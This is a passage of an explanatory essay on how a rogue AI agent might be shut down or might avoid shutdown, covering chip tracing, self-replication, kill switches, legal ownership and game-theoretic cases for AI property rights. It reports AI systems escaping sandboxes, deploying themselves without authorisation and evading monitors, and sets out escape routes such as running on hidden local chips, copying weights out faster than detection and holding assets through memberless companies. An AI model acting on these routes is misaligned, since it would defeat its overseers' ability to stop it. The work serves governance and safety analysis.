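Little of this applies to a small holding. A million B200s and their servers would draw about 1.8 gigawatts, close to the output of two large nuclear reactors, while twelve B200s would fit in a corner of an ordinary commercial building. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that running a model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could train it.

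An agent can also make itself harder to find by running a smaller model on local hardware. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI, conclude that the most reliable place to detect an escaped agent is the network traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models. An agent using a local model sends no such traffic. It would probably reason less well, but for some purposes that wouldn't matter much.

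The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, which might be enough for the treaty it has in mind between the United States and China. But if the world had 10 million leading chips, the untraced 1.5 percent would be 150,000 chips, enough for 12,500 agents with twelve chips each. Some of the traced chips would also be in countries that refused to act.

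### Agents that copy themselves

In November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. It considers how future agents might obtain their own model files, earn or steal money, buy computing power with it and run more copies of themselves, until there are too many in too many places for anyone to shut them all down. The three researchers found no decisive barrier to this but were unsure how serious a threat it would be. No agent had done it at the time.

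In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that an agent would need abilities that current systems had not fully demonstrated to escape and gather resources by itself, though systems were quickly getting closer. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, METR's 2026 study of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic found that models at all four could start small unauthorised deployments inside the company. Such deployments run on diverted machines, and the company can shut them down once it finds them. To survive outside the company, an agent would also have to keep finding money and willing hosts.

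Copies protect an agent only if it makes them in time. Colgan and colleagues note that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. In other words, the agent escapes when

time to copy and restart < time to detect + time to act.

Copying a 1-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. Limiting a data centre's outgoing traffic can therefore give people much more time to respond.

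The AI Futures Project's plan goes much further. It would keep the most capable models in data centres with so little outgoing bandwidth that copying one out would take decades. For a 1-terabyte model to take 20 years to copy, the connection would have to be limited to about 13 kilobits a second, slower than most home modems of the late 1990s. A larger model would allow a somewhat faster connection, but it is hard to see how such a data centre could serve many customers.

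### Proposals for an organised halt

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) examines what governments would need to jointly stop dangerous AI work. It treats compute as the main point of intervention and grades each measure by how ready the technology is.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Track chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
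| Inspect data centres | High |
| Monitor or restrict use at the data centre | High |
| Shut down chip factories and verify it | High |
| Move AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Chips that report their own location | Low |
| Chips that enforce limits on their own use | Low |
| Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Low |

Most of the measures that are ready to use involve people monitoring large buildings, and most of those that would cover a dozen chips in an unregistered location don't exist yet.

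Barnett and colleagues also describe a moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival countries could easily check compliance, because chip production is concentrated in dozens of expensive, fragile factories. But it would leave every existing chip running. An agent whose model already existed would lose only the chance to expand onto new chips, and as existing chips wore out, the remaining ones would become more valuable to it.

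This limit affects any halt that focuses on training. To stop an already trained system, governments have to restrict running it. Barnett and colleagues warn that preventing the use of a powerful model becomes very hard once its files are public. They hope to exempt consumer computers, but only if advanced models have not already spread and dangerous uses still need a lot of compute.

Better technology would weaken these controls over time. *Introducing Plan A* says that a government might hide 1.5 percent of chips, but would need more than a decade to gain a decisive AI advantage with them. It also accepts that if scientists could train a dangerous system on ordinary university hardware, no agreement between countries that distrust each other could hold, since anyone might be hiding a few machines.

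### Kill switches

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had escaped its sandbox and broken into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to halt them. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that it would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when necessary. The bill was still in committee in mid-September, when California's governor set up an expert panel that would consider a kill switch among other measures.

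A kill switch is easy to build for a model on its developer's own servers. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, as saying that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. He thought local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far, but called a worldwide shutdown almost impossible.

Some companies are automating the decision. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a procedure at OpenAI in which an AI monitor reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff if it looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the procedure depends on the monitor recognizing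 danger reliably. In tests at Anthropic, half of 40 simulated attacks got past a monitor in all ten trials, and only eight of the 40 were caught every time.

Colgan and colleagues describe escalating responses to a system that has escaped its operator's control. The developer or cloud company can revoke the agent's passwords and network access, but the agent may have accounts that nobody knows about. The developer can shut down the model, unless copies are running on somebody else's machines. The data centre's operator can switch off the site. If the operator refuses or can't be reached, network companies could cut every connection, but they would have to find them all. The last resort is to cut the building's electricity. Even this might not stop the agent quickly, because backup power kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost their connection to the grid.

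A switch inside the chip would avoid much of this. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a signal from the authorities every minute and stop if none came. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar operating licence for chips. Even an owner with direct control of such a chip could use it only as long as the authorities allowed.

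Chips already in use would not have the lock. When Barnett and colleagues wrote, forecasters expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold in two years. If it did, and every new chip had a lock, only about a tenth of all compute would lack one after two years. But that tenth would be as large as the entire stock when the rule began, and agents trying to avoid the lock could identify the chips without it. The signal would also become a target, since anyone able to block it could shut down every hospital and company that relied on the chips.

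### RAND's study of the worst case

If an agent has spread around the world, people may not know which machines to disconnect. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures the United States might take alone in such an emergency. It assumes a system so dangerous that governments would accept enormous damage to stop it.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse about tenfold, so many data centres might survive, though the electricity grid might not. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

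Another option is to shut down the internet. Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all twelve stopped, most lookups would probably fail after about a day. This would badly affect people, but an AI agent could store the numerical addresses and use them directly. Physically cutting connections would mean disabling more than 1,500 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Even if this worked, it would only contain the agent. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and they couldn't use the internet to coordinate.

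Vermeer finds the remaining option, using other AI tools, relatively more promising but highly speculative. One kind of tool would spread from machine to machine and use up the processing capacity the rogue system needs. Another, which he calls hunter/killer AI, would look for copies of the system and delete them. A tool independent enough to defeat the rogue system might also be hard to control.

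A rogue system's pursuers would have a large advantage in compute. They could use whole data centres openly, while the system would have to gather computing power from many separate machines, getting past each one's defences. If ability depends heavily on compute, an agent that had scattered itself to avoid shutdown might be too weak to defend its copies.

Vermeer thinks that if people can identify the machines, cutting power to a data centre or region would probably work better than any global measure. This approach depends heavily on finding them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US officials facing a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to establish who was behind the attack.

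## Legal ownership and the risk of confiscation

Having a court seize the machines and money an AI agent uses is usually an easier and less drastic way to stop it than cutting the power to a data centre. The agent can't object, because it doesn't legally own these assets.

### Who owns what an agent earns

No country appears to let an AI system own property in its own name. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under American law, an AI system has no rights or duties and is itself the property of whoever created it. The owner may copy, change or delete the system and keep whatever it earns. If someone breaks an agreement with the system, it cannot sue.

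When a business rents a model and runs an agent on it, its contract with the developer normally lets it keep the agent's revenue. Some of what an agent produces may belong to nobody, because a US appeals court ruled in 2025 that a work can't have copyright if its only author is a machine.

An AI agent that holds the only key to some bitcoin controls the coins but doesn't own them. A court that obtained the key would give the coins to the agent's owner or to whoever lost them, not to the agent.

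Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law against granting it in 2022, and North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, plants, the weather and other things. This list suggests that legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns to give rights to lakes and rivers as about software. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would specifically bar AI systems from owning bank accounts, land or digital assets, and from serving as company directors or managers.

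The Ohio bill mentions directors for a good reason. Companies aren't human either, and they own a large part of the world's property.

### A company with no people in it

In the mid-2010s, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing American law might already let a company hold assets for an AI system. The method has four steps:

1. A person sets up a limited liability company and is its only member.
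2. The person signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. The person transfers money or other assets to the company.
4. The person resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The company is still a legal person, so it can own the assets and sign contracts without anyone having to recognise the AI system as a person. The AI system makes decisions that are binding under the company's founding document, and no human member is left to overrule it.

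One reply is that the company wouldn't last, because under the model statute that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Defenders answer that the founder could write the agreement to avoid this rule, or set up two companies that own each other, so that each always has a member. No court seems to have ruled on either arrangement, and a judge who saw it as a trick might well reject it. Corporations are less promising, because Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be human.

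*How to Count AIs* reports that another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, expected companies run by algorithms to be useful mostly for crime and argued for banning them. If they were banned, their founders might just move to wherever the rules are weakest.

Even if the method works, it removes only one of the people who can stop the agent, the owner who could empty the company's account. The company still needs a bank, and banks ask who is behind a company before they open an account. The host of its machines and its electricity supplier can also refuse to serve it.

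### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* proposes a type of company called an *A-corp* (short for "algorithmic corporation"), which people would own and AI systems would run. The company could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. A public register would list its owners.

An AI manager would use a secret digital key to act for the company. It could issue limited permissions to other AI systems, allowing one to inspect a network but spend nothing, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check each permission against the register in a fraction of a second. The company would be liable for everything done with its keys. A manager that gave full permissions to an AI system with different goals could lose all the company's assets, and no court would help recover them.

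The proposal rests on the same premise as the fear of accumulation, that an agent needs resources for almost any goal. If that's true, whoever can take those resources away has leverage over what the agent does. Courts could fine an A-corp that broke the law, confiscate its assets or dissolve it. These penalties would work even on an agent that felt no fear, as long as it avoided actions likely to leave it without the means to reach its goal.

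Suppose an agent could make $50,000 by defrauding a customer, with a 30 percent chance that a court finds out and takes both the proceeds and everything else in the A-corp. The fraud brings in $35,000 on average. If the A-corp holds $100,000, the agent risks an average loss of $30,000, so the fraud pays. The average loss rises to $60,000 if the A-corp holds $200,000, and the fraud no longer pays. In this respect an agent becomes easier to govern as it gets richer, which is a serious argument against treating all accumulation as dangerous.

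However, this leverage covers only assets that a court can reach, which excludes bitcoin that an agent keeps in self-custody and chips that it uses without the owner's knowledge. *How to Count AIs* accepts that voluntary registration wouldn't be enough, since some sellers prefer not to know who is buying. It proposes eventually requiring agents that do business with the public to act through A-corps, and requiring businesses to check the agents' credentials. A model copy that evaded this system would have trouble buying compute from legitimate sellers, but it might not need much, because a dozen chips can run a very large model.

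An A-corp would give the agent itself little security. If the human owner's aims differ from the agent's, the owner can take out all the assets as dividends and close the company. An owner making good money might let the agent spend some of it on its own goals, but wouldn't have to.

### Why each side would strike first

Salib and Goldstein, who also helped write the A-corp proposal, go further in their own article. They argue that people should give AI systems their own rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, because doing so would make people safer. They support this argument with a two-player game between humans and AIs.

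The AIs in the game have goals that partly conflict with what people want. They can plan strategically and are very roughly as capable as people, so neither side can be sure of winning a fight. Salib and Goldstein judged that the systems available when they wrote were below this level. Each side can attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals. People can attack an AI system by switching it off or retraining it.

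The table gives the AIs' payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

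Salib and Goldstein blame the law for part of this. A company owns all of its AI system's time and earnings, so anything the system does for its own goals is a loss to the company. A system that shares 80 percent of the company's goals is worth more than one that shares 40 percent, so the company has reason to replace the second with the first. The system can foresee this, and also that the police would side with the company. Threatening to punish it for resisting adds no further deterrent, because it already expects to lose everything.

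The result depends on the model's assumption that an attacker does better against a peaceful opponent than it would by living in peace. If an attack on people would probably fail, and so was worth only 2,000 to the AIs, they would leave peaceful humans alone. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

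A law that only protected AI systems from deletion would not reliably prevent conflict between AIs and humans. Suppose that owners can still make the systems work for them, with a payoff of 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for humans. The AIs prefer this to rebelling, which would give them 1,000, and humans prefer it to leaving the AIs alone, which would give humans 3,000. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such deal could work, because humans would need more than 3,000 and the AIs more than 1,000, with only 3,999 to divide. Anything this kind of law gives the AIs also comes at people's expense, so the AIs would have reason to doubt that people would keep it.

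### What contracts and property add

Trade can make both sides better off. Suppose a buyer values some goods at 6 and the price is 3. An honest exchange leaves each side with 3, compared with 1 if they don't trade. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay ends up with 5 and leaves the seller with nothing. A seller who takes the money and delivers nothing gains just as much. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade. If a court makes the cheat pay damages and costs, a side that cheats ends up with only 2, so both do better by keeping their word.

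An AI system that agreed to develop a vaccine in return for computing time would need property rights as well as a contract, because otherwise its owner or a government could take the computing time away. It would also need to be able to sue for damage, because if people could freely destroy AI systems, the offers they made to those systems would be closer to threats.

Courts couldn't enforce a contract in which the two sides promised not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to sue in. But they can enforce a series of contracts, each for one vaccine. Each trade earns each side 3, so after 1,667 trades each has 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. The prospect of future trade keeps both sides peaceful.

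Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience, and remark that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. This is true only if the players are patient enough. If each side values every trade at a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth

3 / (1 − δ),

which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, a side that values next year's gains at less than about 80 percent of this year's would do better to attack, however long the trading could go on. A risk of being replaced has the same effect as impatience. An AI system that expected a newer model to take over its work within a year or two would have much less reason to wait.

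The model also fixes the prize for attacking at 5,000, no matter how rich the two sides become. If an attacker could keep its own earnings and take the other side's too, the prize would be about 10,000 after 1,667 trades. Both sides would then need to be more patient than at the start, unless each trade had also become more valuable.

The peace also depends on neither side knowing when the trading will end. If both knew which trade would be the last, each would want to attack just before it. Expecting this, each would then want to attack one trade earlier, and so on. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails once people have nothing left that AIs want to buy. They think this could take a long time, because even an AI system that is better than people at everything has limited compute and may gain by paying people to do the less valuable work.

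### Trust, strength and growing power

Even with rights in place, mutual attack remains a possible outcome, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Let V be what a side expects to earn from peaceful trade, and q the chance that the other side will be peaceful. Trading is the better choice when

q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

A side that expects 1,667 trades has to be 99.9 percent sure that the other side's intentions are peaceful. At 2,000 trades it needs to be 50 percent sure, and at 5,000 trades only 9 percent. Peace therefore becomes possible at 1,667 trades, but it takes many more to make it safe. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by showing publicly that people intend to trade.

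The share of resources each side legally owns may also come to differ from what it could win by force. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 percent from fighting. If each owns half, both prefer peace. But if the AIs' chance of winning rose above 62.5 percent, they could expect more than half of the original resources from a war. People would then have to give up some of the property they legally owned to keep the peace.

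Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. But none of the groups studied could copy itself or expected to become far more capable than the other within a few years.

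Property rights would help AIs grow stronger. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI system could use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needed peace with humans. They would therefore forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence, and from improving themselves without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI system escape control, even if it had not yet caused harm.

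They also argue that granting AI systems rights can hardly make a conflict more likely, since in their model a conflict is almost certain without those rights. Anyone who thinks people could keep such systems under control without granting them rights has reason to reject this step. On that view, letting an AI system accumulate property could be what makes it dangerous.

### The fear of being next

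Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, doesn't assume that AIs will want to hire people. Guive Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He imagines a future in which AIs do all the work and people live off what they own. He thinks AIs with property of their own would still respect human property, because any AI that helped to rob people would have to wonder whether it would be next. (Taking an owner's property by law or by force is called *expropriation*.)

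Assadi uses the example of Alaska, where everything apart from federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it all, and they would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason they don't take the property is that nobody would feel their own was safe afterwards. People would stop investing, and the states would find less to buy with what they had taken.

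He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized factories and crops and tried to eliminate private trade. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he says industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so confiscation can't account for the entire decline.

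A short calculation shows how much fear the argument needs. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth, and the AIs would divide it among themselves in proportion to what they already have. Suppose also that doing so would add a chance q that each AI later loses everything. An AI gains from the robbery only if

(1 − q) / (1 − h) > 1,

or in other words if q is smaller than h. If people own 2 percent of all wealth, an added risk of just over 2 percent is enough to protect them. If they own 80 percent, the added risk has to be above 80 percent. This leaves out the cost of fighting and the damage to the economy, both of which would help to deter the AIs. But it suggests that the fear of being next protects people least while they still own most of the world. During that time they would need some other protection, such as being able to switch the AIs off.

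Another benefit Assadi expects from AI property rights is that developers would have a commercial reason to build systems that want to repay the cost of their training. The developer of a system that could keep its own wages would recover that cost only if the system chose to pay.

### Rules that leave people out

The fear of being next deters AIs from confiscating people's property only if they can't find another rule that protects AIs and excludes people. Assadi considers three such rules: property rights for a single superintelligent system, property rights only for AIs that coordinate far better than people, and property rights for all AIs but no humans.

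His argument wouldn't apply to a single dominant system, which would have no other AIs to worry about. He thinks such a system is unlikely because it would take an extremely fast burst of progress. In early 2026 he put the chance of AI software rapidly improving itself in this way at 5 to 10 percent, since a shortage of chips and data would slow it down. If the chance is higher, property rights are less reliable.

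He also doubts that AIs could coordinate perfectly. Even fully rational parties can fail to agree if they hide what they know or can't bind themselves to keep a promise. AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce their agreements, but one of them could hide a flaw in it that a weaker AI might be unable to detect. He adds that large differences in skill needn't lead to theft, since Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach but doesn't take his stock. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because the ice cream seller is protected by police and courts that don't answer to Amazon. People would not have that protection if AIs ran the police and courts.

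Filan raises a harder problem in the AXRP interview. AIs could agree to expropriate only owners who no longer produce anything, which would protect every productive AI but not people. Assadi replies by describing three types of AI, from the weak type A to the strong type C. Type A may be productive now, but one day it will be as obsolete as people are and will have only its savings. It should therefore oppose a rule that allows unproductive owners to be expropriated.

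This reply assumes that AI progress continues and that older AIs can't keep up. Assadi himself noted that developers might keep upgrading AIs, but asked why they couldn't upgrade people too. Filan answered that AIs are probably much easier to modify, because developers can inspect their workings and record how they were trained. If Filan is right, AIs could have a way to avoid obsolescence that people lack, and much less reason to protect people who had become obsolete.

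History supports the objection more than Assadi allows. He discusses the Cherokee, who had taken up the settlers' style of farming and had treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their land. Six years later, the US army drove most of them out. Assadi argues that this hurt Americans because other tribes no longer trusted their promises. But white landowners did not conclude that the government would take their farms next, and the American property system kept working for them. Everyone could see which group was in danger, and the distinction between people and AIs would be at least as clear.

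Assadi accepts that in Tasmania taking everything was probably in the settlers' interest. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and the gap in technology was enormous when the British arrived. Settlers killed many Tasmanians in a brief war, and the colony then removed most of the survivors. Thousands of people today trace their descent from the Tasmanians, although Assadi writes that they died out. His claim that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with is also doubtful. In 1831 George Augustus Robinson, acting for the colonial government, promised the leader Mannalargenna that his people could stay in their own country if they stopped fighting. The government sent them to an island in Bass Strait instead. If the two sides could negotiate, the lack of anyone to enforce the promise was as much of a problem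 as the gap in technology.

Assadi concludes that people would be in most danger if a powerful and separate society of AIs appeared suddenly. If many kinds of AI gradually joined companies alongside people, it would be harder to draw a line between the two groups. This seems right, and it may be the best argument for mixing human and AI ownership. It is harder to single out an A-corp with human shareholders for confiscation on the grounds that its owners are human than to single out a person who owns a house and some land.

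Property itself might not survive. Whoever controlled the most capable AI systems might not need a majority stake in any company, and new rulers have often dispossessed existing owners during great upheavals. An AI system that cared deeply about people might also redistribute wealth for their benefit. But developers try to train their models to respect the law, and the executives and officials who oversee them mostly have savings and investments. Property could last because nobody had both the power and the wish to abolish it. Assadi's argument can't settle this, because it starts from the premise that many AIs already depend on property.

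### Would people respect what an AI owns?

The same fear that their own property could be taken next should deter people from confiscating AIs' property, but it may be weaker in this case. A homeowner who heard that the government had confiscated AI systems' savings would probably not worry about her house. AIs also cannot vote, so a politician who proposed confiscation would lose no votes from them.

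Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful. They point out that foreign companies and many immigrants can't vote either, yet governments seldom tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless. Such taxes would destroy the trade that made the rights useful. But foreign companies have human shareholders who can complain, and often a government that takes their side, while an AI system that owned property in its own name would have neither.

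They also mention the Portuguese Inquisition, a more worrying precedent. It targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and made its victims surrender everything they owned. Foreign merchants who had lent them money couldn't get it back, and became reluctant to do business with Portuguese traders in general. The damage to trade was severe, but it didn't save the victims. Still, the case suggests that lenders, customers and business partners might speak up for an AI system's property, because they would lose money along with it.

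People might also act early because they expect an AI system to become too strong to challenge later. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. Any of these rights would make people's promises less believable, since people would have more reason to break them while they still could.

Assadi thinks that refusing AIs any property would also be risky, because it would give them all the same grievance and make a conflict between AIs and humans more natural. He compares this to slave revolts, in which rebels have sometimes killed free people indiscriminately. The comparison holds only if AI systems would object to working without pay, which depends on how developers train them.

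### What title is worth in a dispute

Suppose an AI agent has paid $1 million in advance for a year of computing, and the data centre's owner switches the machines off after eight months for no good reason. Under present law, the agent has no claim. The person or company named on the contract can demand the unused third of the money, about $333,000, and perhaps compensation for other losses, but doesn't have to spend any of it on the agent.

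If the agent had legal rights, it could bring the claim itself. Switching it off without cause would then be a breach of contract, and some owners would keep it running to avoid paying damages. This would make the agent more secure in ordinary business disputes.

But a court would usually award money rather than order the owner to turn the machines back on. The money might arrive a year later, and an agent with no other machines could not run in the meantime, so it could not instruct a lawyer either. Legal title would protect an agent much better if the agent already had other machines to run on.

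Legal title gives an owner the least protection against a government. A company that obeys a court order to freeze an agent's money or hand over the agent's machines has broken no contract. The US Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and these protections cover companies as well as people. An A-corp could probably rely on them, but an AI system with no legal personality could not. Even if the agent won in court, it would depend on officials and banks to carry out the judgment, so the judgment would be another claim that others could withdraw.

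## When people cannot or will not cut an AI system off

A claim that other people could stop honoring is still secure if they would lose too much by doing so, as with most bank deposits. An AI agent's control of its money and machines could become equally secure if the people who serve it would lose too much by stopping, or couldn't agree to stop together.

### Power as someone else's dependence

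A rule from sociology helps to show when this would happen. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship rather than to a person, so it means little to say that somebody has power without saying over whom. His rule is

P_ab = D_ba,

or in words, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A provides, and falls as it gets easier for B to find it elsewhere. The rule also applies in reverse, so B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. If the two depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but each may still have a great deal of power over the other.

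Emerson left open exactly how the two factors combine. Baldwin's test is what a party would give up by going without. In a business relationship, this can be roughly measured as the money the party would lose after making the best alternative arrangement it could.

By this measure, a data centre's owner hardly depends on an agent that rents twelve chips for $1 million a year. An owner who dropped the agent and took two weeks to find another tenant would lose about $38,000 in rent. If the agent had fixed its price in January 2026, the owner might have gained by replacing it, because rents for recent chips had more than doubled by November. The agent would lose all its machines, so the owner has nearly all the power. Getting richer helps the agent only if it becomes an unusually large customer or can pay for somewhere else to run.

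Customers may depend heavily on an AI agent. How much they would lose by dropping it depends on how useful it is and how hard it is to replace, not on the agent's own wealth. Suppose a company saves $10 million a year by having an agent keep its accounts. If a rival service could take over at once and save it $9.5 million, the company would lose $500,000 a year by dropping the agent. If no rival existed, it would lose the full $10 million.

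A customer's dependence on an agent protects the agent only if the customer can influence someone able to switch it off. Emerson thought of such relationships as a network in which each affects the others. A hospital that relies on an agent can't keep the agent's machines running, but it can complain to a politician or to the data centre's owner, who may also have the hospital as a customer.

Emerson also described four ways the weaker party can reduce its disadvantage. It can want less of what the stronger party supplies, find other sources, make the stronger party value the relationship more, or join with others so that the stronger party has nowhere else to go. People who depend on an agent could do all of these, and so could an agent that depends on a cloud company. The agent could, for example, switch to a smaller model that needs fewer chips, or rent from several companies. Copies of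 an agent could also bargain with the cloud company together, as workers in a trade union do with an employer.

### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

Officials at Britain's foreign ministry once asked the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. His answer became the essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, which describes six properties that make unplugging harder. Enough of any one of them can make a system hard to unplug.

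| Property | Meaning | What money or compute can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | Compute speeds up its thinking, but not deliveries, construction or bank transfers |
| Imperceptibility | People miss its growing power or its harmful aims | Money can spread small holdings over many accounts; large ones are harder to hide |
| Robustness | No single failure stops it | Money buys this directly, as extra copies and sites |
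| Dependence | People would lose something if it stopped | Money can pay for a cheap or free service, but people have to choose to rely on it |
| Defence | It can resist or deter an attempt to stop it | Money can hire lawyers and lobbyists; compute can run cyberattacks or propaganda |
| Expansionism | It copies itself or grows | Both, until it runs out of machines or buyers |

Sourbut singles out expansionism because it often leads to the others. An agent that started with one copy and doubled the number every week would have 16 after four weeks, which people could easily overlook, and more than a million after 20 weeks, if it could find enough machines to run them.

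He expected dependence to be the most immediate difficulty, though, and thought that emotional attachment to AI systems might create as much pressure against unplugging them as economic need. Dependence is also the hardest property for an agent to buy. A rich agent that nobody uses can pay for extra sites, but it has no customers who would object if it disappeared.

### The arithmetic of refusal

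How hard it is to cut an agent off depends on whether its suppliers can replace one another. Suppose any of ten cloud companies could host an agent, and each refuses with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the agent still finds a host about 65 percent of the time.

Now suppose that an agent needs ten different services, each with a single supplier who has a 0.1 probability of refusing. The chance that all ten agree is again 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. An agent whose suppliers rarely refuse can therefore be easier to stop than one that almost every supplier turns away, if the second agent needs only one of them to agree.

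Most agents would need several services and have some choice of supplier for each. Suppose an agent needs five services, each with ten possible suppliers, and each supplier independently has a 0.9 chance of refusing. The agent then gets all five services only about 12 percent of the time. If the chance of refusal falls to 0.5, it gets all five more than 99 percent of the time. Moderate public distrust would hardly affect such an agent, but near-universal distrust would probably stop it.

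Having more possible suppliers of a service raises an agent's chance of getting it, but slowly. If each possible host has a 90 percent chance of refusing, the agent needs 29 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding one that accepts. Extra suppliers of one service also can't make up for another service that has only one supplier. If the local electricity company has a 30 percent chance of refusing and the agent can't run anywhere else, its chance of running is at most 70 percent, however many banks and repair firms it can call on.

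### When one order reaches every supplier

These figures assume that suppliers decide independently, but a government order can make them all refuse at once. If the ten cloud companies would refuse only under an order that binds them all, and the chance of that order is 90 percent, each company still refuses with probability 0.9. But the agent's chance of finding a host falls from 65 percent to 10 percent. Adding more companies doesn't help the agent unless the order can't bind some of them. If the government issues the order but it binds only eight of the ten, and the other two each independently refuse with probability 0.9, the agent finds a host 19 percent of the time.

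For an agent that needs all ten of its suppliers, a shared cause of refusal has the opposite effect. If each supplier independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the agent gets everything it needs 35 percent of the time. If they would refuse only because of an order to all of them, and the chance of that order is 10 percent, the agent gets everything it needs 90 percent of the time, because the refusals all happen together. An order therefore adds most to people's power over an agent that has many alternatives.

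A real example occurred in the United States in February 2026, although the order applied to an AI company's customers rather than an AI agent's suppliers. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic, effective immediately (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). Defence technology firms stopped using Claude, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, even though Anthropic said Hegseth had no authority to impose the ban.

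Emerson's theory suggests why that authority mattered. He saw authority as power that a group gives to an office and limits. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty would support the demand, but they would side with the professor if the dean demanded that the professor polish the dean's car.

Courts partly blocked the government's attempt to cut off Anthropic. In August, a federal judge in California called the supply chain designation behind the broad ban "illegal and baseless" and found it was retaliation for the company's public criticism (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a narrower exclusion under a different law. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon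 could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. An AI agent can't sue, so it would depend on a supplier or customer to bring such a case.

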